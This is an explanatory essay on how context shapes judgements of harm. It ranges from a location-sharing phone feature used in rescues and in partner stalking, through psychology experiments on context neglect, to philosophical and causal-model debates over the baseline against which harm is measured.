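# How context shapes judgements of harm, and why people misjudge harm when they leave it out

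## What harm is, and three ways context enters a judgement of it

A judgement of harm is a judgement about whether something sets back a person's well-being or interests, and how badly. People make such judgements when they decide whether to press charges, give a child a phone, or sell or ban a product. Often they have little more than a short description, such as "an app that shows other people where you are". But how much harm the app does depends heavily on things the description leaves out, including who uses it, on whom, and what else those people could do. Philosophers have asked how far harm itself depends on facts like these. Psychologists have run experiments to find out when people notice such facts, overlook them, or are swayed by irrelevant ones. Researchers in computing have put similar questions to technologists (anyone who researches, designs or builds technology), who often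 have to judge the harms of something before anyone has used it.

### Harm and wrong

Most of this work treats harm as a setback to someone's well-being or interests. In *Harm and Self-Interest*, the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg says a person has an interest in something when she stands to gain or lose depending on how it turns out. Nearly everyone has an interest in their own health and in having enough money, but finishing a book or raising a family is an interest only for people who have made it a lasting goal. A strong wish alone doesn't create an interest. A football fan with no bet on the match may badly want his team to win, and be miserable when it loses, without having been harmed. Philosophers still disagree about whether a setback must be measured against some alternative and, if so, which one.

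Even on this simple account, judging harm requires context. Suppose a hit-and-run driver knocks down a boy in the street. A passing stranger may be very upset, but on Feinberg's view the driver has left the stranger's interests largely unaffected. The boy's father has a lasting stake in how his son's life goes, so the driver has harmed him as well as the boy. A film of the accident would show two distressed adults, but viewers would need to know that one is the boy's father to judge the harm to each.

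Harming someone is different from wronging them, which means treating them in a way that gives them a legitimate complaint. A professional tennis player who loses a tournament, or a shopkeeper whose rival brings out a better product, may suffer a terrible setback without being wronged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Limits of Law* explains that Feinberg later used "harm" more narrowly when asking what the criminal law may forbid. He counted only setbacks that come from wrongdoing as harms, which excludes those of the tennis player and the shopkeeper.

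The philosopher Arthur Ripstein gives an example of the opposite case, a wrong without a harm, which Healey (2017) builds on in *Interests, Wrongs, and the Injury Hypothesis*. While you are out, a man lets himself into your house without damaging the lock and naps in your bed. He brings clean pyjamas and a hairnet, and leaves no trace. He has plainly wronged you but seems to have done you no harm. Some philosophers reply that you have an interest in controlling who enters your home, and that he harmed that interest even if you never find out. Healey has some sympathy with that reply but thinks the wrong does not depend on it. On his account, people's interests in privacy and autonomy justify a general rule against strangers using their beds, and the intruder wrongs you by breaking it, even if this particular nap did you no harm.

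This matters for interpreting the experiments, because in many of them participants judge how wrong an act is, or whether it is permissible, rather than how much harm it does. A fact about the case can change one judgement without changing the other.

### One phone feature, three kinds of context

A common phone feature lets chosen people see on a map where the phone is. In October 2022 somebody in Oregon reported a hiker overdue. The caller used a find-my-phone app to work out which trailhead the man had parked at, which helped the search, according to The Star's *Hiker gets lost in Oregon overnight, rescuers say* (2022). In February 2026 an avalanche at a ski resort in Washington State buried Michael Harris for hours. His wife used Apple's Find My app to help the ski patrol locate him, according to Good Morning America's *Trapped skier speaks out after wife helps locate him* (2026).

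The same location-sharing feature can endanger a woman who has left a violent man if her phone still shows him where she is. She may have switched it on years earlier, when she had no reason not to, and it works the same way now as it did then. *Privacy professionals need to be aware of tech abuse*, from the IAPP, an association of people who work on privacy, points out that couples often enable such services while a relationship is healthy, and that the services become tools of control if it turns abusive.

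No single fact separates the good cases from the bad. Whether the person watching is a partner doesn't, because Harris's wife was a partner. Who is using the device doesn't either. *The things we're complaining about, we're providing as well* (Brookfield, Fyson and Goulden, 2025) drew on interviews with British professionals who work on domestic abuse and with women who had lived through abuse involving technology. After a separation, women and the professionals supporting them were using the same kinds of app and camera that abusers use. These helped to gather evidence and made women feel safer, but they could also let the abuse continue.

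*Security and Privacy Product Inclusion* (2024) cites a US government survey in which 13.5% of women and 5.2% of men had at some time been stalked by an intimate partner. These figures cover all stalking, with or without a phone, so they indicate how many people might have reason to fear the feature, not how many it has harmed.

When people say that a judgement of this feature "depends on context", they may mean any of three things.

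Context may mean the *circumstances of the case*, the facts around an act that can change how harmful it is. If a woman's phone shares her location, for example, the circumstances include who sees it, what his relationship to her is, whether and when she agreed, whether she can turn it off without his noticing, and what he will do if he notices. Leaving out such facts is *context neglect* if the judge would accept them as relevant. This condition is needed because nobody can consider everything, and many facts, such as the colour of the phone, don't matter. Neglect is easy because people given a bare description tend to imagine a harmless case. *Users' Activity Logs* (2026) describes interviews about Google's activity records in which participants approved of location tracking by an authorised person for safety. The researchers had to add that a violent partner could use the same feature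 for stalking. If those participants would have agreed that this affects how safe the feature is, they had neglected context.

Context may also mean the *comparison set*, the other cases a person sees or has recently seen when judging this one. A reviewer who has spent the morning on spyware that records phone calls may find location sharing rather mild. If she has spent it on weather apps, the same feature may look intrusive. The danger to the woman in hiding is the same in both cases, so at least one of these reactions is mistaken. But comparisons can also help the reviewer notice relevant facts. If she compares the feature with a version that stops sharing after a day unless the owner renews it, she may see for the first time that the designers could have avoided part of the risk. The availability of a safer design was a circumstance of the case all along. Researchers call judging a case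 on its own *separate evaluation* and judging it side by side with others *joint evaluation*, and neither is automatically the right way to judge.

Lastly, context can enter through the *surroundings of the judge*, such as her mood, a smell in the room, or the room itself. By definition these have no bearing on the case, so a judge who is swayed by them has usually made a mistake. Emotion needs care because it can belong to either the case or the surroundings. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), which tests how language models respond to changes in a moral dilemma, separates emotional detail written into the dilemma from emotion that experimenters induce beforehand, for example with a film clip. A victim's terror, if the story mentions it, is part of what happened to her, but gloom left over from a film is not. Surroundings do occasionally improve a judgement. A reviewer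 who works in the offices of a women's shelter, for example, may judge better because the room keeps reminding her of facts that belong to the case.

### When a judgement of harm is mistaken

A judgement may change with context because the facts differ, so the change alone does not show an error. Three tests can provide the further evidence needed.

The *forecast test* compares a prediction of harm with what happened. Suppose a security team predicts that Bluetooth trackers and hidden spyware will account for most abuse of technology by partners and relatives, and puts its effort there. *Digital abuse by partners and family members* (2026) reports a German survey in which 175 professionals at women's shelters and counselling services gave estimates from their previous four weeks of work. They estimated that abusers far more often signed in to women's accounts, used their phones, or linked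 the women's messaging apps to a computer of their own. The paper notes that signing in and linking a computer are regular features. The team's forecast therefore looks wrong, though the evidence is imperfect, because the victims themselves did not answer the questions and professionals with a special interest in the subject may have been more likely to take part. A single bad outcome is also not enough to refute a forecast. If a designer put the chance of misuse at one in a thousand, one stalked user would be consistent with that estimate, but fifty among the first thousand users would refute it.

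The *contradiction test* can reveal a mistake without any information about outcomes. If a person rates "your partner can see where you are" as harmless and "your partner can track your movements" as dangerous, but agrees on reflection that the two phrases describe the same thing, at least one of the ratings is wrong. The test doesn't show which one. It also doesn't apply if the person sees a real difference between the phrases or had a reason to change their mind between the two ratings.

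Under the *missing-fact test*, a judgement counts as mistaken if it changes once someone supplies a fact that the judge accepts as relevant. Meyer and Atiénzar Prieto (2025) cite research by Australia's online safety regulator in which one in ten Australians thought it "reasonable to expect to track a partner using location-sharing apps". Suppose one of them learns that the partner being tracked is frightened and has asked for it to stop. If he now calls the tracking harmful and says he should have thought of that, his first answer suffered from neglect. If he had only meant that tracking is fine in a happy couple, he made no mistake, because the new fact describes a different case. The test uses the judge's own standards, so it doesn't identify a mistake when a man hears that she is frightened and does not care. It can also give the wrong result when the person supplying the facts picks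 only those that support one answer.

A difference between two groups' judgements does not by itself show that either is mistaken. If hikers rate location sharing as harmless and people who have escaped violent partners rate it as dangerous, each group may be right about its own situation. The two may also weigh safety against privacy differently. Knowing where an opinion came from does not show that it is mistaken either. The young people whom Meyer and Atiénzar Prieto studied had often first encountered location tracking at home, through parents anxious about their safety, and the researchers think this makes them more willing to accept surveillance from friends and partners. That may well explain the attitude, but showing that it is mistaken would still require a failed forecast, a contradiction or a missing fact.

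### How researchers study these judgements

Much of the evidence comes from experiments with *vignettes*, short written cases that participants read and judge. *Random assignment* means that chance decides which version of a case each participant gets, so on average the groups differ only in what they read. Researchers can compare groups that each judged a different version, which is a *between-subjects* design, or compare each person's answers to several versions, which is a *within-subjects* design. A *replication* repeats a study, usually with new people, to see whether it gives the same result.

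An experiment's design affects which errors it can reveal. A within-subjects study can show that one person contradicts herself, but a participant who sees both versions may guess the point and make her answers consistent. A between-subjects study avoids that problem, but no single person in it has contradicted herself. A difference between its groups is evidence of contradiction only when both groups read the same case, in versions that a person who saw both would want to judge alike. The design is also a form of context, since people who see one version judge it separately and people who see several can compare them. *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments* describes experiments in which ordinary people's ethical rankings of treatments reversed depending on how the researchers asked for them. It concludes that a typical experiment teaches us about moral judgement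 in one task and one mode of presentation, and that many older findings need rereading with that in mind.

In a vignette, the relevant details have already been selected for the reader, which is part of the work of judging. *Discerning What Matters (2025)*, another paper on the moral abilities of language models, describes how a typical vignette is edited. The writer keeps only details whose moral importance is unmistakable, chooses loaded verbs such as "steal" or "save", and ends on an explicit dilemma. Readers assume, as they would in conversation, that every detail is there because it matters. A participant who reads that the woman's former partner has threatened her can hardly miss his importance, whereas someone designing the feature has to think of him unprompted. Vignettes are therefore good at showing what people do with a circumstance once they know about it, but much weaker at showing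 whether they would have thought to ask about it.

In *The Importance of Context in Moral Judgments*, the psychologist Chelsea Schein (2020) argues that in ordinary life we know who did what, where and when, can often infer why, and may know the people involved. Theories of moral judgement often rest on people's responses to cases without this context: "poorly guarded trolleys, strangers with odd sexual proclivities", and abstract principles. (In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone turns it towards one other person.) Schein argues that restoring the context would make the cases truer to life, and might also help psychologists predict moral behaviour and understand how morals change.

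Her article introduces four papers, which the Association for Psychological Science summarises in *New Special Collections*. In one of them, *The Moral Psychology of Raceless, Genderless Strangers*, Neil Hester and Kurt Gray point out that asking whether people condemn "shooting someone" is very different from asking whether liberals or conservatives condemn a white police officer's shooting of a black suspect. In another, Edward Royzman and colleagues report five studies of people who seem to want genetically modified food banned whatever its benefits. They found that these people had not understood the question or could not answer it as put. Once the researchers clarified it, almost none of the participants remained absolutely opposed.

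*Being blind (or not) to scenarios used in sacrificial dilemmas* recounts how philosophers invented the bare cases as thought experiments, deliberately leaving out real-world detail to test one principle at a time. Psychologists then used the cases to develop important theories. Hester and Gray themselves grant that anonymous characters help to isolate factors such as intention and causation. Problems arise when someone treats the answers as a guide to what people will think or do in a fuller situation.

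Studies of how much context changes people's answers to moral dilemmas have found mixed results. FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012), in *What we say and what we do*, found that real moral choices could dramatically contradict the choices people made in hypothetical versions. As the researchers added context to the hypothetical problem, the answers moved step by step towards what people really did, so answers to the bare version were poor predictions of behaviour. Gold, Pulford and Colman (2014), in *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real*, studied an effect from a standard trolley case, in which judgements depend on the role of the person who acts, and found that it reversed in a more familiar setting. But Carron, Blanc and Brigaud (2022), in *Contextualizing sacrificial dilemmas within Covid-19 for the study of moral judgment*, rewrote a dilemma about sacrificing one person to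 save others so that it took place in the pandemic. In their first experiment, the more realistic version did not make participants more willing to choose the sacrifice.

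## Philosophical arguments that harm depends on context

### The standard definition and its baseline

The most widely accepted definition of harm, according to Richens, Beard and Thompson in *Counterfactual harm* (2022), compares what happened to a person with what would have happened otherwise. Philosophers call it the *counterfactual comparative account* (a counterfactual is a statement about how things would have been). On this account an event harms someone if and only if she would have been better off, on balance, without it. Write W(e) for how well her life goes with the event e, and W(not e) for how well it would have gone without. Then:

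harm = W(not e) − W(e)

A positive number is a harm of that size, and a negative number is a benefit. The qualifier "on balance" is needed because many things that benefit a person also hurt them. Eggleston (2025), in *Some Acts Really Harm*, gives the example of a parent who uses moderate force on a child resisting a vaccination. The parent harms the child in one respect, but probably not all things considered.

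Suppose a doctor treats a sick woman, who ends up at 60 on a scale from 0 to 100. She would have ended up at 20 with no treatment and at 90 with the best treatment available. If "without it" means no treatment, the calculation is 20 − 60 = −40, so the doctor benefited her by 40. If it means the best treatment, the calculation is 90 − 60 = 30, so the doctor harmed her by 30. The medical facts are the same in both calculations, but the *baseline*, the state of affairs that supplies the first number, is different. The words "without it" don't specify which baseline to use.

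### Two kinds of case that cause trouble

The formula sometimes gives an answer that few people believe. In one example, Batman thinks of giving Robin a set of golf clubs but decides to keep them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so by the formula Batman harmed him. Most people would say that Batman merely failed to benefit him. Without a distinction between the two, people would constantly be harming one another by not giving presents.

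Beckers, Chockler and Halpern show in *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) that adding details to a story can easily change whether an act seems harmful. Suppose Batman is a professional golfer, Robin has been his reliable caddy for years, and Batman has bought him new clubs at the start of every past season. Given this history, Batman quite plausibly harms Robin by keeping the clubs instead of giving them to him. They make the same point about tips. A customer who leaves no tip plausibly harms a waiter in the United States, who depends on tips and almost always gets one, but does not harm a waiter in a European country where nobody expects a tip.

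The other kind of case is *preemption*, where one cause acts before another that would have had the same effect. Alice steals Bob's golf clubs. If she hadn't, Eve would have stolen them a moment later. Bob loses his clubs either way, so W(not e) − W(e) is zero, and by the formula Alice hasn't harmed him. Yet somebody has plainly harmed Bob, and it can't be Eve, because she never touched the clubs.

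Cases like these have led some philosophers to abandon the concept of harm. Ben Bradley, whom Beckers and colleagues quote, called it a "Frankensteinian jumble" and wanted to replace it with more coherent concepts. Most philosophers have instead tried to repair the baseline against which harm is measured.

### Rival baselines

Once we add a few details to the patient's case, the answer is different for almost every baseline that philosophers have proposed. Suppose she was at 70 on the day she came in and was getting worse fast. Most clinics would have given her a standard treatment that would have left her at 75. If the doctor hadn't chosen the treatment he did, he would have sold her a herbal remedy that would have left her at 15. If he had been off that day, a colleague would have given her the best treatment.

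| Baseline for the patient who ends up at 60 | Her level there | What the doctor did to her |
|---|---|---|
| Her own state on the day she came in | 70 | Harm of 10 |
| The doctor does nothing | 20 | Benefit of 40 |
| The doctor does what he would otherwise have done | 15 | Benefit of 45 |
| The clinic's usual treatment | 75 | Harm of 15 |
| The doctor is absent | 90 | Harm of 30 |
| The best treatment available | 90 | Harm of 30 |

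The simplest way to judge whether an act harmed someone is to compare her condition before and after it, but this test fails. The philosopher Alastair Norcross imagines a dying patient whose suffering is growing. The best treatment also causes suffering, though less than the illness would have caused. The patient is worse off after the treatment than before, but the doctor has clearly helped.

Many people use "if it hadn't happened" to compare her outcome with the result of whatever this doctor would otherwise have done. This baseline sounds more careful, but it can turn cruel acts into benefits. Norcross imagines a basketball coach with a violent temper who chokes a woman for irritating him. Without his anger-management classes, he would have attacked her even more violently, so on this baseline the choking benefits her. In general, the crueller someone is, the more of his cruel acts will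 count as benefits, because he would usually have done something worse otherwise. Eggleston, who defends the standard account against Norcross on other points, agrees that this version of it is hopeless.

Measuring harm against what people normally do explains the cases of the tips and the caddy's clubs. Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, contextual integrity, similarly relies on the norms of the setting that information comes from. The weakness of this baseline is that a norm can itself be bad. If every clinic in the country gives a poor treatment, the baseline implies that no patient who receives it is harmed, even if the clinics could easily have done better.

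Some philosophers try to define harm without comparing the outcome to an alternative. Elizabeth Harman, whose account Richens and colleagues discuss, holds that you harm someone if you cause him pain, discomfort, disease, deformity, disability or death. Richens and colleagues object that a thief who takes half of your lottery winnings has harmed you, although having half a jackpot is not a bad state to be in. The theft counts as a harm only when compared with having the whole jackpot.

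### Norcross: the conversation supplies the alternative

In *Harming In Context* (2005) and *Morality by Degrees* (2020), Norcross argues that it is a mistake to search for the correct baseline against which to measure harm. On his view, an act harms a person if and only if it leaves her worse off than "the appropriate alternative" would have, and the conversation in which people discuss the act helps determine which alternative is appropriate. He holds that the fundamental moral facts are comparisons, such as that this act is worse for her than one alternative and better than another, and that there is no further fact about whether it harmed her regardless of context.

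Norcross imagines that his father's will leaves him half the estate. Without a will he would have inherited all of it, but he has been a bad son and deserves none of it. If people are discussing the plans he had made for the whole sum, the appropriate alternative is probably that he gets everything, and someone who says "his father harmed him" is right. If they are discussing what a bad son he was, the appropriate alternative may be that his father cuts him out, and someone who says "his father benefited him" is also right. The two claims are compatible, though they seem contradictory, because each compares the will with a different alternative.

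The same would go for the patient. "The doctor harmed her" can be true when her family are discussing the treatment she should have had, and "the doctor helped her" can be true when a charity is discussing whether it was worth sending a doctor to the village at all. Here harm depends on context in a stronger sense than in the caddy's story. The caddy's expectations are circumstances of the case, but the topic of the family's conversation is not a fact about the patient or the doctor, and it can change years after the treatment without anything having happened to her.

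Norcross defends this drastic view by arguing that the more ordinary baselines fail. Besides the choking coach, he uses an example about buttons to argue against the baselines "the agent does nothing" and "the agent is absent". A scientist has wired a victim to a machine with a hundred buttons, numbered 0 to 99. If nobody presses a button within thirty seconds, the victim will suffer agony. Button 99 reduces the agony very slightly, 98 reduces it slightly more, and so on down to 0, which prevents all pain. The scientist lets a passer-by press any button or none, and she presses 99.

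The victim would have suffered slightly more if she had done nothing or never come in, so she has benefited him on both baselines. Norcross finds this incredible, since she could have spared him all of the suffering by pressing a different button.

### Eggleston's defence, and Norcross's reply

Eggleston accepts the conclusion that Norcross finds incredible. He holds that the passer-by did benefit the victim slightly, but is also a monster because she could have done vastly more without any sacrifice. Calling an act a benefit doesn't mean praising the person who did it. He thinks Norcross's intuition comes from rules of thumb that usually work. Acts that deliberately cause pain are nearly always harmful, and choosing the worst of a hundred options usually is too, but neither rule applies in the scientist's setup.

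Eggleston tests the intuition by reversing the story. Angela finds a similar machine, which will give Vincent extreme pleasure if nobody touches it. Button 99 takes away a little of that pleasure and button 0 takes away all of it. She presses 99. Eggleston says that if Norcross's reasoning about the victim were sound, it would also show that Angela has benefited Vincent, since she leaves him with enormous pleasure when she could have left him with none. But it seems much more natural to say that she harmed him slightly. This is a good reason to distrust the quick inference from "she could have done something far better" to "she harmed him". It is a weaker objection to Norcross's theory as a whole, because he can accept that Angela harmed Vincent, since in almost any conversation about her the obvious alternative would be to leave the machine alone.

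Eggleston also adds eleven buttons to the original machine, one that changes nothing and ten that make the agony worse. Pressing 99 still has the same effect on the victim. If Norcross now calls it a benefit, his verdict has changed because of buttons that nobody pressed. If he still calls it a harm, Eggleston finds that even harder to believe when there are so many worse buttons. In *Harm, Context, Blame, and Significance* (2025), Norcross answers that it is still a harm. Pressing 0 is just as easy as before, so in nearly every conversation people would still compare pressing 99 with pressing 0.

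Norcross then uses Eggleston's defence against him. If the passer-by did benefit the victim, that fact adds nothing to our judgement of what she did once we know what each button does and how little effort it takes to press. It doesn't make her choice any better, even on Eggleston's own view. Norcross concludes that if the standard account is right, harm hardly matters for ethics.

Norcross's most effective reply concerns the two baselines that Eggleston defends. He adds a bystander who wanders off when he sees the passer-by at the controls, but who would have pressed 0 if she had not been there. If she had been present but idle, the victim would have suffered the full agony, so by that baseline she benefited him. If she had been absent, the victim would have suffered nothing, so by that baseline she harmed him. At most one of the baselines can be right. The patient's case has the same structure.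 She gains 40 compared with a doctor who does nothing, and loses 30 compared with an absent doctor whose colleague steps in. Anyone who wants a single true answer to whether the doctor harmed the patient has to choose a baseline, and Eggleston doesn't.

Eggleston also objects on linguistic grounds. If Norcross is right, a person could truthfully say, "Yesterday, knowing all the facts, I called the act a harming, and what I said was true, but the act was not a harming." That sounds like saying, "Yesterday I truthfully said it happened in Colorado, but it didn't happen in Colorado." Every competent speaker knows that words such as "I" and "here" refer to different things depending on the speaker or place, but nobody seems to know this about "harm".

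Norcross replies that the strangeness depends on how we report the earlier remark. Someone who has travelled since yesterday can say, "Yesterday I uttered the words 'it happened here', and they were true, but it didn't happen here." He also points to words that people once thought had a single fixed standard, such as "polite" and "sacrilegious". Many people now accept that what counts as polite depends on whose manners are in question. And since philosophers disagree so much about what harm is, any theory of it, including Eggleston's, implies that many people have misunderstood the word.

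This leaves the argument about language roughly even. "Polite" shows that a whole society can fail to notice that a word depends on a standard. But when two people disagree about whether something is polite, asking "by whose manners?" usually helps, and they will see why it matters. Whether people would respond the same way to "harmed compared with what?" is partly a question for psychologists, who have tested what people compare a case with.

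### Sinnott-Armstrong: name the contrast

In *From Contextualism to Contrastivism in Moral Theory*, Sinnott-Armstrong agrees with Norcross that the basic moral facts are comparisons. But he objects to the idea that a conversation can make one alternative "the appropriate" one, because it is unclear whose conversation would count. One person may act on Monday, a second may comment on the act on Tuesday, and a third may hear a recording of the comment on Wednesday. Each may have different alternatives in mind.

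Paying attention to an alternative doesn't make it the appropriate one either. Suppose a defence lawyer tells the jury that his client did a good deed by killing only three people when he could have killed five. Everybody in the courtroom is now thinking about five deaths, but that doesn't make five deaths the right comparison. What people usually do is no better as a guide. If most firefighters would leave somebody behind in a burning building, and only because they are lazy, it doesn't follow that leaving somebody behind is fine. And if we define the appropriate alternative as the one people morally ought to consider, we are using moral words to explain moral words.

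Sinnott-Armstrong's own proposal, *contrastivism*, is to make only claims that state the comparison. Saving nine people from the fire was good in contrast with saving eight, and bad in contrast with saving ten. The treatment harmed the patient in contrast with the best treatment and benefited her in contrast with none. These sentences are true whoever says them and whatever they were talking about before. He suspends judgement on whether the treatment harmed her when no comparison is stated, because answering yes or no would imply that some alternatives really are the relevant ones, and he thinks nobody knows how to show that.

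He admits that this has a drawback. A donor who asks "should I give $1,000?" will be disappointed to hear that she should give $1,000 rather than $100, and should not give $1,000 rather than $10,000. He replies that both statements are true and that people are more likely to agree on them. They also place the gift accurately on a scale from worse to better, which helps us match our praise or anger to what someone did. But a court that has to award damages will need to pick one comparison.

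Norcross thinks the two views are close, and he is happy to replace "appropriate" with "relevant". He denies that he has to give a general method for picking the alternative, because we use other words well without one. If two people disagree about whether the basketball player LeBron James is tall, they may have different ideas of how tall a professional player should be. Once they have said so, nothing is left to explain. Norcross also likes the emphasis on conversation, because what a speaker can convey depends partly on what the listeners expect.

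The comparison with "tall" works well when two people are only trying to describe something. It is less reassuring when one of them has an interest in the answer, like the lawyer or a company that wants to call its product harmless. In these cases Sinnott-Armstrong's rule is more useful in practice, because it requires the lawyer to say "in contrast with killing five", which lets the jury see what he is doing.

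### Writing the baseline into the definition

Computer scientists came to the same problem because they want machines to avoid harming people, which requires an exact definition of harm. They use *causal models*, which are sets of variables with equations that calculate each variable's value from the values of those that influence it. With a causal model, you can change one variable, such as which treatment the patient got, and work out what the other variables would have been.

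Richens and colleagues turn the counterfactual comparative account into a formula that takes a *default action* as one of its inputs. In simplified form:

harm = the sum, over every outcome the default might have had, of (the probability of that outcome) × max(0, value of that outcome − value of the actual outcome)

The "max" replaces negative numbers with zero, so outcomes in which the person would have done worse don't cancel the harm. A second formula with the subtraction reversed gives the benefit. The probabilities are conditional on what is already known about the person, including the outcome of the actual treatment.

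If the default for the patient at 60 is no treatment, which would certainly have left her at 20, the harm is max(0, 20 − 60) = 0 and the benefit is 40. If the default is the best treatment, which would certainly have left her at 90, the harm is 30 and the benefit is 0. These results match the earlier sums, but the formula adds information when the default's outcome is uncertain. Suppose the best treatment had an 80% chance of bringing her to 100 and a 20% chance of leaving her at 50, which still averages 90. Then the harm is 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 0 = 32, and the benefit is 0.2 × 10 = 2. The difference is still 30, but the benefit of 2 reflects the chance that the doctor's choice left her better off than the best treatment would have.

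Richens and colleagues think the choice of default depends on the question someone is asking. If a patient dies after a treatment and we ask whether it harmed him, we usually compare it with no treatment. If the doctor neglected to give a treatment that the guidelines required, we compare that omission with giving the treatment. If a bystander with no duty of care did nothing, the default is doing nothing, so he failed to benefit the patient but did not harm him, though he may still have behaved badly. The same applies to the golf clubs. Keeping them is the default for a friend, but handing them over is the default for a shop clerk when the customer has already paid.

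Beckers and colleagues instead use a *default utility*, a level of well-being that someone can reasonably expect. On their definition, an act harms a person if it leaves her below that level and it caused this outcome rather than a better one. *Quantifying Harm* (2022), a companion paper, defines the amount of harm. For each alternative, it takes the default level or the level the alternative would have produced, whichever is lower, and subtracts the actual level. The harm is the largest result. If the patient could expect the clinic's usual 75, the doctor harmed her by 15. If she could expect perfect health, at 100, he harmed her by 30 and not 40, because the best treatment would only have brought her to 90. This definition also handles cases where nobody could have done better. A diner who can only tip in cash and gives the waiter the $5 in her wallet hasn't harmed him, even though the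 customary tip would have been $20.

The two groups have argued about which version is better, partly over a pair of treatments for a disease that kills half of those who go untreated:

- Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom die of the disease.
- Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%.

Both treatments leave 80% of patients alive, but Richens and colleagues report that doctors systematically prefer Treatment 1. If the default is no treatment, Treatment 1 does no harm because it never kills anyone who would have lived without it. Treatment 2 harms 10% of patients, since half of the 20% it kills would have recovered on their own. Beckers and colleagues object that with this default a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody. They take a cure as the default, since cures are available, and compare each option with all the others. Treatment 2 then harms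 all of the 20% it kills. Treatment 1 harms 16%, because 20% of its patients die and Treatment 2 would have cured four in five of those. Both analyses favour Treatment 1, by different margins. The objection about treating nobody is fair against a rule that always uses no treatment as the default, but Richens and colleagues explicitly reject such a rule.

Causal models also help with preemption, though they raise new problems. Beckers and colleagues discuss a case in which Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a cannonball would have killed him. They ask what would have happened without the heart attack, while holding fixed the fact that the cannonball didn't kill him. Batman would have lived, so the heart attack caused his death and harmed him. Richens and colleagues reach a similar result for the stolen golf clubs by counting only the direct effect of Alice's theft on Bob and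 ignoring its effect on Eve. But Richens and colleagues also point out that holding facts fixed can give the wrong answer. Suppose an officer could swim out to a drowning soldier, but one enemy sniper will shoot if he does and another will shoot if he doesn't. The officer stays on the bank, and the second sniper kills the soldier. If we hold fixed that the first sniper didn't fire, a rescue would have worked, which wrongly implies that the officer harmed a man he couldn't have saved. Beckers and colleagues object that choosing which effects to count gives the person building the model a lot of freedom to get the answer they want.

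That freedom extends to the list of alternatives. Beckers and colleagues describe a driverless car with a stationary car in its path. It needs to give its owner, Bob, ten seconds' warning before he takes over, but it will crash in eight, so it swerves into a fence and injures him slightly. The manufacturer considers two options, hitting the fence or hitting the car, and concludes that the injury was justified because hitting the car would have been worse. Bob says there was a third option: the car could have alerted him and he would have steered round the obstacle. The model doesn't settle who is right, but it shows that they disagree about whether Bob could have avoided the crash, which can be investigated.

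Judgements of harm can conflict even when the baseline is stated. *Counterfactual Harm* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025) describes three hypothetical options for a patient with tuberculosis. With no treatment, one patient in six dies within a year and the rest keep a dormant infection. Strong antibiotics cure half of patients, with side effects, and leave the other half with a highly drug-resistant form. Weak antibiotics cure one in six without side effects and leave the rest with a less resistant form. A doctor might compare two options at a time by asking how likely the patient is to do worse on the new one. Strong antibiotics do worse than no treatment for at most half of patients, and weak antibiotics do worse than strong ones for at most half, so each switch looks acceptable. But together the two switches take the patient from no treatment to weak antibiotics, which do worse than no treatment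 for at least two thirds of patients.

The circle appears because the method counts how many people do worse and ignores by how much. Being spared death counts the same as being spared nausea. Sawant and Stensrud avoid the circle by giving each outcome a value and comparing the treatments' average values, but then the ranking depends on the values chosen. With one plausible set, strong antibiotics come first and no treatment last. Another set, which keeps the six outcomes in the same order from worst to best, reverses the ranking. So a full statement of a harm needs a baseline, the alternatives, and a judgement of how much each outcome matters to the patient.

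People who build software often choose a baseline for harm at the start and give it little thought afterwards. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) deals with programs that help experts classify things, for example by narrowing down the possible answers. Its baseline is the expert working alone, so the program can only do harm in cases the expert would have got right unaided. This is a sensible way to protect people from a bad tool, but it leaves out some bad outcomes. If a doctor gets a diagnosis wrong with the program and would also have got it wrong without it, there is no harm on this definition, even if a better program would have saved the patient. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines harm by comparing two actions, the first of which is better on average, and counting the individuals who would have done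 better with the second. Its results therefore apply to the particular pairs of actions it compares.

### Does a harm always count against an act?

Whether an act harms someone is a separate question from whether the harm is a reason not to do it. According to *A Simple Analysis of Harm*, people with quite different moral theories can hold that if an act would harm people and some alternative wouldn't, there is some moral reason against it. The British philosopher Jonathan Dancy denies that anything works as a reason in this uniform way. He sets out his view, called *holism* about reasons, most fully in *Ethics Without Principles* (2004). On this view, a feature that counts against an act in one case may count for nothing in another, and may even count in favour of the act in a third.

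Dancy argues that the same fact can be a reason for different beliefs in different contexts. Normally, if something looks red to me, that is a reason to think it is red. But if I know I have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, its looking red is a reason to think it is blue. He sees no reason to think moral reasons work differently.

Deserved punishment is a natural example of how the moral force of a harm might depend on context. When a judge heavily fines a man who cheated pensioners out of their savings, the fine leaves him worse off than he would have been without it, so on the standard account it harms him. If a burglar had taken the same sum from an innocent man, the loss would be a strong reason against the burglary. But a holist can say that the cheat's loss isn't a reason against the fine, and may be a reason for it, since a fine that cost him nothing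 would be no punishment.

Dancy argues from holism to *particularism*, the view that sound moral judgement doesn't depend on principles. He thinks that if any feature can change its force from case to case, a rule such as "harm always counts against an act" will be false, and people should look closely at each case instead.

Philosophers who believe in principles, or *generalists*, have two good replies. The first is that the harm to the swindler does count against the fine, but something else outweighs it. Suppose two fines would satisfy justice equally well and one would hurt him less. Most people would choose the milder one, which suggests his suffering was a reason against the fine. A strict believer in retribution will answer that if the milder fine is less than the swindler deserves, it doesn't satisfy justice equally well. So the example convinces only people who already think that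 deserved suffering is bad.

The other reply is to accept that the force of a harm changes and build the change into a fuller principle. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge argue in *Principled Ethics* (2006) that holism is compatible with principles. One could hold that the pleasure an act gives is a reason for doing it if and only if the pleasure isn't sadistic. Pleasure would then sometimes be a reason and sometimes not, as Dancy says, but the principle would cover every case. Similarly, one might hold that the fact that an act harms someone counts against it unless he deserves the harm. This principle would account for both the judge and the burglar.

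A particularist will say that the exceptions have no end. Suppose the swindler's neighbour breaks into his house and takes the same sum to punish him. The swindler deserves to lose the money, but the neighbour has no authority to take it, so the principle needs a clause about who may punish. It needs more clauses for boxers, who have agreed to be hit, and for a shopkeeper whose rival brings out a better product. The particularist concludes that a rule with endless exceptions is hardly a principle. The generalist can answer that each clause is itself general. The clause about authority to punish, for example, applies to every vigilante. People also learn to judge new cases from a limited number of examples, which would be hard to explain if there were no pattern.

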